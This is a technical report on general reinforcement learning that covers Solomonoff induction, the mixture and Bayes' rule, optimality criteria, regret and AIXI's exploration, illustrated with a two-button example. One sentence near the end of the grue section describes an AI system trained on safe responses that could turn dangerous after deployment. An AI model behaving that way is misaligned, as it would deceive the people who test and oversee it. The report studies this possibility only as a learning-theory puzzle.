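# Induction and exploration in general reinforcement-learning agents

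## The setting: unknown environments, two problems and the measures of success

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. Nobody tells it how its environment works or which actions are good. Most of the theory deals with simple environments in which a fixed set of situations keeps recurring. General reinforcement learning drops that restriction and studies how an agent should behave when the environment could be almost anything a computer can simulate.

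The field took shape around 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the theory of sequential decisions. Many of its agents would need unlimited computing power, and nobody proposes to run those as they stand. Researchers assume unlimited computing power to see which problems would remain. Chess would be solved, since a large enough search of the game tree settles every position. An agent would still have to learn an unknown environment, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and decide when to stop learning and start collecting rewards.

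### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. The history $h_t = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ lists all actions and percepts before step $t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, and a human supervisor might give the rewards.

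An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_t a_t)$ of the next percept from the whole history and the current action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ of each action from the history. The two together fix the probability of every possible history:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{t+1}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,\nu(e_k \mid h_k a_k)$$

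The agent does not know the true environment, $\mu$. The agent and the environment interact only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program playing chess, but Leike concedes that it is often false for a machine that is part of the world it acts in.

The usual theory assumes much more. In a finite Markov decision process there are finitely many states, each observation shows the agent its current state, and the next percept depends only on that state and the current action. An agent in such an environment needs no memory. In Leike's example, a shopper does need memory, because the supermarket shelves don't show what is missing at home. Treating the entire history as the state makes any environment Markov. But the history keeps growing, so no state occurs twice, and the agent can't learn by the standard method of visiting each state many times and averaging the results.

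Typical proofs also assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a bound that shows how much this assumption matters. In the worst case, the reward that a learner loses in a finite Markov decision process grows at least like the square root of the product of the number of states, the number of actions, the number of steps and the diameter, which measures how many steps it takes to travel between states. A state with no way out makes the diameter infinite. A robot that drives off a cliff can't start again, but the problem is easy to miss in video games, where a player who loses restarts the same game.

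### Value and the effective horizon

Rewards never stop coming, so their plain sum may be infinite. A discount function solves this with weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$, none of them negative, whose sum is finite. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t} \,\middle|\, h_t\right]$$

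This is the expected weighted average of future rewards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps it between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.6 is as good as a reward of 0.6 at every step. The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_t)$ is the highest value that any policy reaches from that history.

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which almost no weight remains. At tolerance $\varepsilon$ it is

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

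and ignoring everything beyond it changes a value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is simply $\gamma^k$. At tolerance 0.01 the horizon is therefore 44 steps for a discount of 0.9 and 459 steps for 0.99, however old the agent is. Other weights give an agent that looks further ahead as it ages. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, a case that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, the horizon at the same tolerance is $99t$ steps, which comes to 990 at step 10 and 99,000 at step 1,000. They allow such functions partly because people, too, tend to become less short-sighted with age. Their other reason matters more: whether an agent can learn to act optimally at all depends on how fast its horizon grows.

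### An example with two buttons

The following example is invented for this report. An agent has two buttons, S (safe) and T (try), and might be in any one of three environments.

| Environment | Pressing S | Pressing T | Optimal value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | pays 0.6 | pays 1 each time | 1 |
| Dull | pays 0.6 | pays 0 each time | 0.6 |
| Trap | pays 0.6 until the first press of T | pays 0, and every later reward is 0 whatever the agent presses | 0.6 |

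The basic prior assigns probability 0.1 to Good and 0.9 to Dull. It leaves out Trap, which is added only where permanent damage is the issue.

Under geometric discounting, the current step has a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total weight, so one wasted press of T in Dull lowers the value by 0.06 at a discount of 0.9 and by 0.006 at 0.99. Never pressing T in Good lowers the value by 0.4 at either discount.

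### Induction and exploration

Induction, the older of the two problems, asks what justifies a prediction about an environment when the agent knows only a finite history of it. Suppose T has given a reward of 0 a thousand times. That record fits Dull, but it fits equally well an environment in which T gives 1 from press 1,001 onwards, another in which the change comes at press 1,002, and so on for every later press. No finite record excludes all of these environments, so any reason to favour one over another must come from something other than the record.

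The problem of exploration is deciding when an uncertain action is worth the reward lost by taking it. In the example, pressing T loses 0.6 of reward now for certain, in exchange for a chance of earning 0.4 more at every step from then on. An agent that knew its environment would not face this problem.

A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever she predicted today, so she faces only the problem of induction. For an agent, induction and exploration are linked, because it gets evidence only about the actions it takes. If it presses only S, its predictions about S are flawless, but it learns nothing about T. If its beliefs about T lead it never to press T, it never gets the evidence that could test them, and better induction does not solve this problem.

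### The mixture and Bayes' rule

The standard formal answer to the first problem starts from an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of environments the agent treats as possible, and a prior $w$ that gives each of them a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The mixture $\xi$ is their weighted average:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

The average runs over the probabilities that the environments assign to whole sequences of percepts, given the actions. After a history $h_t$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior,

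$$w(\nu \mid h_t) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_t)}{\xi(h_t)}$$

so an environment gains weight when it gave the history a higher probability than the mixture did. (The policy's own probabilities appear in both $\nu(h_t)$ and $\xi(h_t)$ and cancel.) The mixture then predicts the next percept with the posterior weights, and it behaves like one more environment, in which one can compute values and look for an optimal policy. Recent work keeps this construction: *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) starts from a countable class and positive weights in just this way.

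In the two-button example, the mixture assigns probability 0.1 to a reward of 1 on the first press of T. If the reward is 1, the posterior of Good rises to 1, and if it is 0, the posterior of Dull does. Pressing S leaves the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, no matter how many times the agent does it. One press of T is enough to identify the environment because both environments are deterministic, so a single wrong percept eliminates one of them. In stochastic environments, evidence can shift the weights without eliminating either environment. If T in Good gave a reward of 1 only half the time, a first reward of 0 would lower the weight of Good from 0.1 to about 0.053.

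All this requires the true environment to be in the class. Leike calls this assumption rather weak when the class contains every computable environment, and it is weak compared with assuming a finite Markov decision process. But an agent that averages over all computable environments is not itself computable, so an environment that contains a second such agent can fall outside the class.

Under this assumption, Leike proves that for any policy $\pi$, the estimate $V_\xi^\pi(h_t)$ approaches the true value $V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ with probability 1 when the agent follows $\pi$. The theorem covers only on-policy prediction. Off-policy estimates, for actions the agent never tries, can stay wrong for ever.

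### Bayes-optimality

What would count as solving the second problem? One answer is to trust the mixture completely. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest value in the mixture:

$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h_t) = V_\xi^*(h_t) \quad\text{for every history } h_t$$

By the agent's own beliefs, no other policy does better. The value of a fixed policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior. Under the basic prior, always pressing S therefore has a value of 0.6, and always pressing T has a value of 0.1. An agent told which environment it was in would expect $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$, and no policy can exceed that in the mixture. In this example, exploration could therefore add at most 0.04 to the value of always pressing S.

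Bayes-optimality applies from the first step and automatically accounts for the value of exploration, since the calculation includes what the agent would do with the information. Its weakness is that an agent is optimal only relative to its prior. AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture over all computable environments that favours short programs, shares this weakness. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers once conjectured AIXI would converge to optimal action in every computable environment, but that it does not for some choices of prior.

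### Asymptotic optimality

A less subjective test compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment $\mu$. The agent passes if the gap $V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ converges to zero for every $\mu$ in the class. Versions of the test differ in the type of convergence they require.

Strong asymptotic optimality requires

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

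so that from some point on the agent is never again far from the best it could do. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that achieves this in all computable probabilistic environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

Weak asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined alongside the strong kind, requires it only on average over time:

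$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Bad mistakes may go on for ever if they take up a vanishing share of the steps.

Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap to vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\left[V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\right] \to 0$$

Here too, mistakes may recur forever, but the probability that the agent is making one at step $t$ must tend to zero as $t$ grows.

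The buttons show how the tests differ. One policy stays with T for good if T ever pays, and otherwise presses T at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and S in between. In Good it is perfect. In Dull, with a discount of 0.9, its value falls short by at least 0.06 at each of those steps, however late, so it fails the strong test. It also fails in mean, because nothing about it is random, but it passes the weak test because the lapses become rarer. A second policy replaces the fixed schedule with a random one, committing at step $t$, with probability $1/t$, to pressing T twice in a row. Between the two presses the gap in Dull is again at least 0.06, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. But it becomes less and less likely at any given step, so the policy is optimal in mean but not strongly. A third policy makes a separate random choice for each press, with no commitment. It passes the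 strong test too, because a value averages over random choices not yet made, which leaves a gap of at most $0.6/t$.

In a class where T might start to give reward at any time, an agent can only find out whether it has by going back to T, even though doing so looks foolish in an environment as simple as Dull.

These tests are seriously limited because they set no deadline. An agent can waste its first billion steps and still pass all of them. Leike and colleagues compare optimality in mean to the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, but without the speed of convergence, and they think concrete rates are likely impossible for classes this large. The tests also measure the gap from whatever history the agent has reached, so an agent that has pressed T in Trap counts as optimal because the best value still available is 0.

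### Regret and recoverability

Regret counts from the beginning. Write $G_m = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m$ for the total reward of the first $m$ steps. The regret over those steps is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}[G_m] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[G_m]$$

that is, the total reward of the policy that was best from the start, minus the agent's own, with no discounting. Always pressing S in Good has a regret of $0.4m$. Pressing T in Trap at the first step has a regret of $0.6m$, so the damage that the asymptotic tests miss shows up here in full. The usual standard for learning is sublinear regret, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero. The policy that presses T at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 meets it easily: in Dull its regret is 6 after a thousand steps and 12 after a million. Low regret therefore does not imply strong optimality, or even optimality in mean.

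For the opposite direction one needs an assumption about the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0$$

where $\pi_\mu^*$ is the optimal policy for $\mu$. The formula compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ on. One has acted optimally all along and the other has followed the worst policy imaginable, and in the limit their prospects have to be equal. Good and Dull are recoverable, because no past press affects what the buttons pay. In Trap the difference stays at 0.6. Leike proves that in a recoverable environment an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret, if the discount weights are positive and never increase and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time itself.

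Geometric discounting satisfies those conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability a much stricter condition than the word suggests. Suppose that after a mistake the agent receives no reward for ten steps, and then everything is as it was and it can again earn 1 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65 per cent of the weight, even if the mistake comes at step one million. The loss never shrinks, so the environment fails the definition even though nothing in it is permanent. Ten lost steps eventually stop mattering only if the agent's horizon keeps growing.

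## Prediction without action: Solomonoff's universal predictor

If somebody else presses the buttons and the learner only watches the rewards and predicts the next one, it no longer has to decide when to explore, and only the problem of induction remains. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives short programs more weight than long ones.

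The data are a sequence of bits $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$, and before each bit the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1. Using bits loses no generality, because computers store all data as bits. An environment here has no actions to respond to, so it gives the probability of the next bit from the bits so far alone.

### Programs as hypotheses

The construction starts from a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run the programs of any other computer once it has read a suitable interpreter. It reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes its output on another, where it can never erase anything. Now fill the program tape with fair coin flips. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits stands at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's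 output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star allows the output to continue after $x$. To avoid counting one program many times with different useless endings, the sum includes only minimal programs, those that the machine has read exactly to the end when it writes the last bit of $x$. The forecast for the next bit is a ratio,

$$M(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{M(x_{1:t})}{M(x_{<t})}$$

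where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$ and $x_{1:t}$ for the bits up to and including it. Computing this ratio amounts to striking out every program whose output contradicts the data and rescaling the weights of the rest.

Some programs print one fixed sequence. Others are samplers, as Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, point out: they use the rest of the tape as a supply of random bits and so simulate a noisy process. Because of the samplers, $M$ agrees up to a constant factor with the universal mixture

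$$\xi=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

in which $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment $\nu$. This length is its Kolmogorov complexity. For a string, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity. A million coin flips typically have a complexity of about a million, since hardly anything shorter than the string itself will reproduce it. Some programs print a few bits and then compute for ever without printing another, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. This is why the class is technically a little larger than the set of computable environments.

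*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) traces the predictor's ingredients to much older ideas. Epicurus said to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations, and the sum keeps every such program. Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, enters through the weights $2^{-\ell}$. The updating follows Bayes' rule. Epicurus's principle alone would not be enough, because giving infinitely many hypotheses the same positive weight would make the total infinite.

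After a thousand zeros from T, the weights can separate Dull from the environments in which T starts to pay at some later press. A program for Dull only has to print zeros forever, while a program for a late change must also contain the number of the press at which the change comes. One standard code writes this number in binary and puts zeros in front, one fewer than the number of binary digits, so that the machine can tell where the number ends. For 1,001 this takes 19 bits, so the environment that changes at press 1,001 gets about 1/524,000 of Dull's weight, if the two programs are otherwise equally long. Together, all the environments that change at press 1,001 or later get about 1/1,000 of Dull's weight. Counting only these programs, the predictor assigns a probability very close to 1 to the next press paying 0, and a slightly lower probability to T never paying.

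A classical alternative, which goes back to Laplace, treats each press as a draw with an unknown chance of giving a reward and places a uniform prior on that chance. After a thousand zeros, it gives the next press a reasonable 1/1,002 probability of giving a reward. But it assigns probability exactly 0 to the hypothesis that T never gives a reward, because a single point has no weight under a uniform prior, and no evidence can change that. Hutter calls this the zero prior problem. Solomonoff's prior avoids it because the hypothesis has its own program and therefore a positive prior probability.

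### From domination to convergence

Nearly everything that mathematicians can prove about the predictor rests on one inequality. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $w$ its prior weight. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and $w\mu$ is one of them, so

$$\xi(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)\quad\text{for every string } x$$

Solomonoff's mixture has a property called domination, which means that it assigns any data sequence, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true distribution assigns it.

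To get from there to convergence, we take logarithms, which gives $\ln\left(\mu(x)/\xi(x)\right)\le\ln(1/w)$, and average over the sequences of length $n$ that $\mu$ generates. The left-hand side becomes the relative entropy between the truth and the mixture, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This relative entropy is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ for every $n$.

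The probability of a sequence is a product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. Its logarithm is a sum, so the relative entropy splits into one term per step. Write $p_t$ for the true probability of a 1 at step $t$ and $q_t$ for the predicted one. The term for that step is

$$d_t=p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}$$

and by a general result, Pinsker's inequality, it is at least $2(p_t-q_t)^2$. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

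$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(q_t-p_t)^2\right]\le\tfrac12\ln\frac1w$$

(If the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, the relative entropy only increases, and the bound still holds.) If the expected sum of squared errors is finite, the sum is finite with probability 1, so the errors must go to zero. Solomonoff published a result of this kind in 1978. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the convergence from a more general theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which makes the proof shorter but gives no numerical bound.

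If the truth has weight $2^{-10}$, the bound is $5\ln 2$, or about 3.47. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the predictor makes fewer than 350 such errors in expectation over the infinite sequence. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 34,700. Each extra bit in the truth's program adds about 0.35 to the bound, so the bound is about 2.8 million if the shortest program for the truth fills a megabyte.

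In the two-button example with the basic prior, suppose someone presses T at every step. If the environment is Good, the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 0.1 and makes no error afterwards, so the squared errors add up to 0.81, against a bound of 1.15. If the environment is Dull, they add up to 0.01, against a bound of 0.053.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter notes that even for a very simple sequence, the universal predictor gives a wrong bit at step $t$ a probability of at least about $2^{-K(t)}$. This bound is larger at steps whose number has a short description. In Dull, the predictor gives more probability to the forecast that T will start giving reward at press 1,048,576 than to the same forecast for a typical press nearby, because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20 and easy to specify. There are infinitely many such numbers. The error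 still goes to zero, but more slowly than any computable sequence with a finite sum.

### Wrong probabilities and wrong guesses

Even with the theorem's guarantee, the predictor can make infinitely many mistakes in a noisy environment. If T produced 1 with probability 0.6 at every press, the best possible guess would always be 1, and it would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If this environment has weight $2^{-10}$, the theorem implies that the expected number of presses at which the universal predictor guesses differently is at most 350, because its probability must be off by at least 0.1 for it to do so.

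For deterministic sequences the stronger claim is true, and it follows from domination. The true environment gives the actual data a probability of 1, so the mixture always gives them at least $w$. Whenever the mixture guesses wrong, it has given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the data so far drops by at least half. With $w=2^{-10}$ this can happen at most 10 times. Each error of 0.1 or more multiplies that probability by at most 0.9, so the limit on such errors improves from about 350 in expectation to 65 with certainty.

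### If the truth is not computable

All of this assumes that the true environment is in the class, and therefore that a computer could simulate it. Sterkenburg treats this as an ordinary, though very general, inductive assumption. Anyone who calls the predictor universal without qualification is committed to the view that nature produces only computable processes, which Sterkenburg finds hard to assess.

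One reply gives up any claim about nature and compares the predictor only with its rivals. Score each forecast by its log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bit that came. A forecast of one half costs 1 bit, and a correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing. In this setting, regret is the total loss of one predictor minus that of another. For the mixture $\xi$ and any predictor $\nu_i$ in it with weight $w_i$, domination gives

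$$-\log_2\xi(x)+\log_2\nu_i(x)\le\log_2\frac1{w_i}\quad\text{for every string } x$$

The formula contains no true environment and no expectation, so whatever the data, a rival predictor with weight $2^{-10}$ can never get more than 10 bits ahead. The argument resembles one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave up trying to show that induction must succeed and argued instead that it succeeds if any method does.

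This covers many cases that seem to be excluded. Suppose that T gives a reward with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and that no program can compute the digits of that probability. The environment is outside the class, but the class does contain a program that draws a probability at random from that range and simulates the button with it. Troiani and Murfet prove a general bound for such cases. For a well-behaved statistical model, the universal predictor's extra loss after $n$ observations, compared with the best setting of the parameters, is half the number of parameters times $\log n$, plus a remainder that does not tend to grow. For the button, which has one parameter, that means about 5 bits after a thousand presses and 10 after a million. The total extra loss is no longer bounded, but the extra loss per press goes to zero.

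A deeper difficulty is that the universal predictor is not computable, unlike the predictors with which it competes. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that it could not be, in an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by setting each bit to a value that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but at every step the predictor loses at least 1 bit relative to a program that prints the sequence. A predictor that converges on every computable sequence therefore cannot be computable.

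Sterkenburg thinks this defeats the reply. If the only possible methods are those a computer can carry out, then no universal method is possible, and he thinks one should say so instead of praising $M$ for coming close. The theory does fail as a recipe for prediction. But Putnam's argument does not change the bounds above, so it does not undermine the theory as an account of what would remain to be solved with unlimited computing power.

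### The choice of machine, and grue

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$, the length of an interpreter for $V$ written for $U$, such that

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\quad\text{for every string } x$$

The constant doesn't depend on $x$, so it stops mattering in the long run, though that may take quite some time. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, a true hypothesis with weight $2^{-10}$ on one machine might have a weight as low as $2^{-1010}$ on the other, which would raise the bound on the squared errors from 3.47 to 350.

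Sterkenburg objects that, although any two machines fixed in advance agree on complexity per bit in the limit as the data grow, someone can look at the data first and then pick a machine that gives them almost any complexity. For example, a machine could print a thousand zeros followed by ones for ever if its program starts with 1, and run the rest of the program on an ordinary machine if it starts with 0. This machine is universal, but after a thousand zeros it gives a weight of one half to the environment in which T is about to pay. If Dull has a 10-bit program on the ordinary machine, that program gives Dull a weight of only $2^{-11}$. The predictor is then almost certain that the next press will pay.

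Goodman's "grue" puzzle illustrates the same point in words. In Hutter's version, an emerald is grue if it is green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and bleen if it is blue until 2020 and green thereafter. Every emerald found by the time he wrote was both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the shorter hypothesis, but it is the longer one for someone who grew up with grue and bleen, because they have to describe green as "grue until 2020 and bleen thereafter".

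The theorem guarantees that the predictor recovers even on the odd machine. There, a truth like Dull has a program one bit longer than usual, so the predictor can make at most 11 wrong guesses, and the first zero that the favoured rival fails to predict eliminates it. A forecaster who expected blue emeralds would similarly have dropped the idea early in 2020. This guarantee is reassuring for pure prediction, but a badly chosen machine can do lasting damage when an agent acts on its forecasts. The guarantee also doesn't answer Goodman's question, which was what made green the better forecast before the date. In 2009 Hutter thought that Solomonoff's theory overcomes the puzzle but expected his arguments to leave many people unconvinced. He called the search for "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in the theory of induction, and probably the hardest.

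In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland try to defend universal induction without relying on a natural machine. They give a reference machine an extra tape $q$ containing all the information the forecaster already has, such as everything on her computer and on the web. They call the machine and tape together her vantage point. If $q$ contains interpreters for every language she knows, none of these languages has a significant advantage, because a program in any of them needs only a short pointer to its interpreter. They still have to choose the underlying reference machine, but they expect that people can agree on one that keeps the constants small.

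This seems a sensible way to settle which languages count, and for emeralds it would presumably favour green, because existing dictionaries and instruments rarely use grue. The result still depends on a starting point, but that starting point is now the tape rather than the machine, and we can at least say what the tape contains. Ebtekar and colleagues restate Goodman's puzzle for AI systems, where a system trained only on safe responses fits "safe" and "safe until deployment, dangerous afterwards" equally well. They don't claim to have solved the puzzle, and they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

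### Simplicity and accessibility

Critics also object that the theory assumes what it should justify. It gives simple hypotheses more weight, so simple worlds are easy for it to predict.

Every learner has to start with some preference among hypotheses, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and its values at 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11. Most people would say that its value at 0 is 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them take each possible value at 0. One of them is $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, reduced to its remainder after division by 19, and its value at 0 is 9. A Bayesian who gives all functions equal weight will give each of the 19 values the same probability at every unobserved point, no matter how many other points she has seen. The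 past success of simple rules can't supply the missing preference either, because concluding that they will work again is another induction, and the same count applies to it.

Sterkenburg accepts that every learner needs a bias, but argues that the convergence theorem doesn't support Occam's razor, the bias towards simplicity, because the proof requires only that the truth have some positive weight. He cites a theorem that the predictors built from coin flips and short programs are exactly the mixtures with computable positive weights, whatever those weights favour. Domination makes the predictor reliable, whether or not its weights favour simplicity.

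He is right about convergence, and the speed of convergence is a weaker argument for simplicity than one would hope. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,024 environments can have a weight of at least $2^{-10}$, which gives a bound of 3.47 or lower. All the others have a higher bound. Some ranking is therefore unavoidable, but the mathematics does not require the top-ranked environments to be simple in any sense that a person would recognise.

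Ebtekar and colleagues more or less concede this. They give up on absolute simplicity and defend a preference for what is accessible, meaning what a short program can produce from the vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for anyone with an internet connection it is highly accessible. Write $M^q$ for the universal predictor with access to $q$, $\mu_p$ for a rival predictor with code $p$, and $L$ for the total log loss on the data $x$. Their main theorem is

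$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le I_q(p:x)+c$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine, and $I_q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $M^q$ would save on these data if it could read $p$ as well. The proof is domination once more. A universal predictor with access to $p$ and $q$ does at most a constant worse than the rival that $p$ defines, so the rival's lead over $M^q$ can't exceed what access to $p$ is worth by more than a constant.

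A rival predictor with next year's sports results in its code will predict them far better than $M^q$, but that isn't a flaw in $M^q$. Older bounds on a rival's advantage grew with the full length of its code. The new bound counts only the information in the code that bears on the data, so adding a billion random digits to the code doesn't raise the bound. A companion theorem shows that a program of $r$ bits that starts from $q$, even with the help of random numbers, produces on average at most about $r$ bits of information about any given data. A short program therefore can't be expected to produce a much better rival.

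This changes Hume's question, which was why the future should resemble the past. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't promise accurate forecasts, only that no method available to the forecaster would have done much better. They prefer this to a guarantee that depends on the complexity of the truth because a forecaster's information limits which rival methods she could have used, but not how complicated the world is. The argument also assumes that the people who design predictors are computable processes, so it still relies on computability, but of forecasters rather than of nature. That assumption is probably easier to accept. The argument is the best available answer to the charge that simplicity is arbitrary, though it doesn't answer Hume's original question.

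Sterkenburg's doubts about practical guidance also still apply. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal excludes no computable predictor until someone fixes the machine. Fixing $q$ narrows the choice, but a method that runs on a real computer still lacks the universality that was the point of the ideal.

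Finally, the guarantee depends on the log loss, which rewards hedging because a forecast of one half always incurs a loss of 1 bit. Suppose instead that the predictor must name the next bit and is penalized for each wrong answer. Putnam's construction, applied to $M^q$ itself, then yields a sequence on which it is wrong every time. Yet one of the two simplest rivals, always 0 or always 1, is right at least half the time, and neither contains more than a negligible amount of information about the data. The bound is therefore false for this kind of loss. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it requires the incomputable predictor, and they speculate that a weaker bound may hold for losses in general. An agent also has to commit to one option at every step, because it must press either S or T.

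## AIXI: what follows from acting on universal prediction

AIXI turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent. The programs in the mixture also take the agent's actions as input, and AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward under their combined forecast. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expected that no other agent without built-in knowledge of its environment would learn significantly faster than AIXI. He could prove only part of what this requires, and the gap in his argument is the problem of exploration.

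### Maximising and averaging in turn

A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads actions and writes percepts, and it has to write each percept before it reads the next action. The universal mixture adds up the weights of all programs that respond to the actions $a_{1:t}$ with the percepts $e_{1:t}$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture, so it is the Bayes-optimal agent for one particular prior. If it lives for $m$ steps and does not discount, its action after the history $h_t$ is

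$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(r_t+\cdots+r_m\right)\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_t\,a_{t:m})$$

Discounting multiplies each reward by its weight $\gamma_k$ and takes $m$ to infinity. Each sum averages over the percepts that could follow an action, and each maximum picks the best next action given the history at that point. The calculation has to look far enough ahead. In Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent rewarded only for winning a game would play very badly if it considered just the next reward.

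Under geometric discounting the same calculation has a shorter form, in which $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$:

$$V_\xi^*(h_t)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h_t a)\left[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V_\xi^*(h_t a e)\right]$$

Nobody could carry out this calculation, because the probabilities $\xi$ are not computable and there are too many futures to compare. With two buttons, three possible rewards and a 459-step horizon, which corresponds to a discount of 0.99, there are about $10^{357}$ futures.

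### How the worth of information enters

AIXI explores because the maxima and sums in its formula alternate. The formula contains no bonus for novelty and no schedule of experiments. The two-button example shows how this works, using the basic prior of 0.1 for Good and 0.9 for Dull in place of the universal mixture, and a discount of 0.99.

Suppose first that all the maxima came before all the sums, so that the agent had to fix its whole list of actions in advance. Pressing S has an expected reward of 0.6 per step and pressing T has 0.1, so the best list is S at every step, with a value of 0.6. The agent would never try T, however long its horizon.

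In AIXI's formula the second action comes after the first percept and can depend on it. If the agent presses T and gets a reward of 1, it knows that it is in Good and keeps pressing T, for a value of 1. If it gets 0, it knows that it is in Dull and presses S from then on, for a value of $0.99\times0.6=0.594$. Trying T once and then choosing the better button is therefore worth

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.594\approx0.635$$

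which is more than 0.6, so the agent explores. The difference of about 0.035 is what the information is worth after paying for the test. An agent that was told its environment would expect 0.64, and the missing 0.005 is the expected cost of one wasted press. Waiting doesn't help either. Pressing S first and T second is worth slightly less than pressing T at once, because S reveals nothing about T and only delays a possible gain.

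### What converges and what need not

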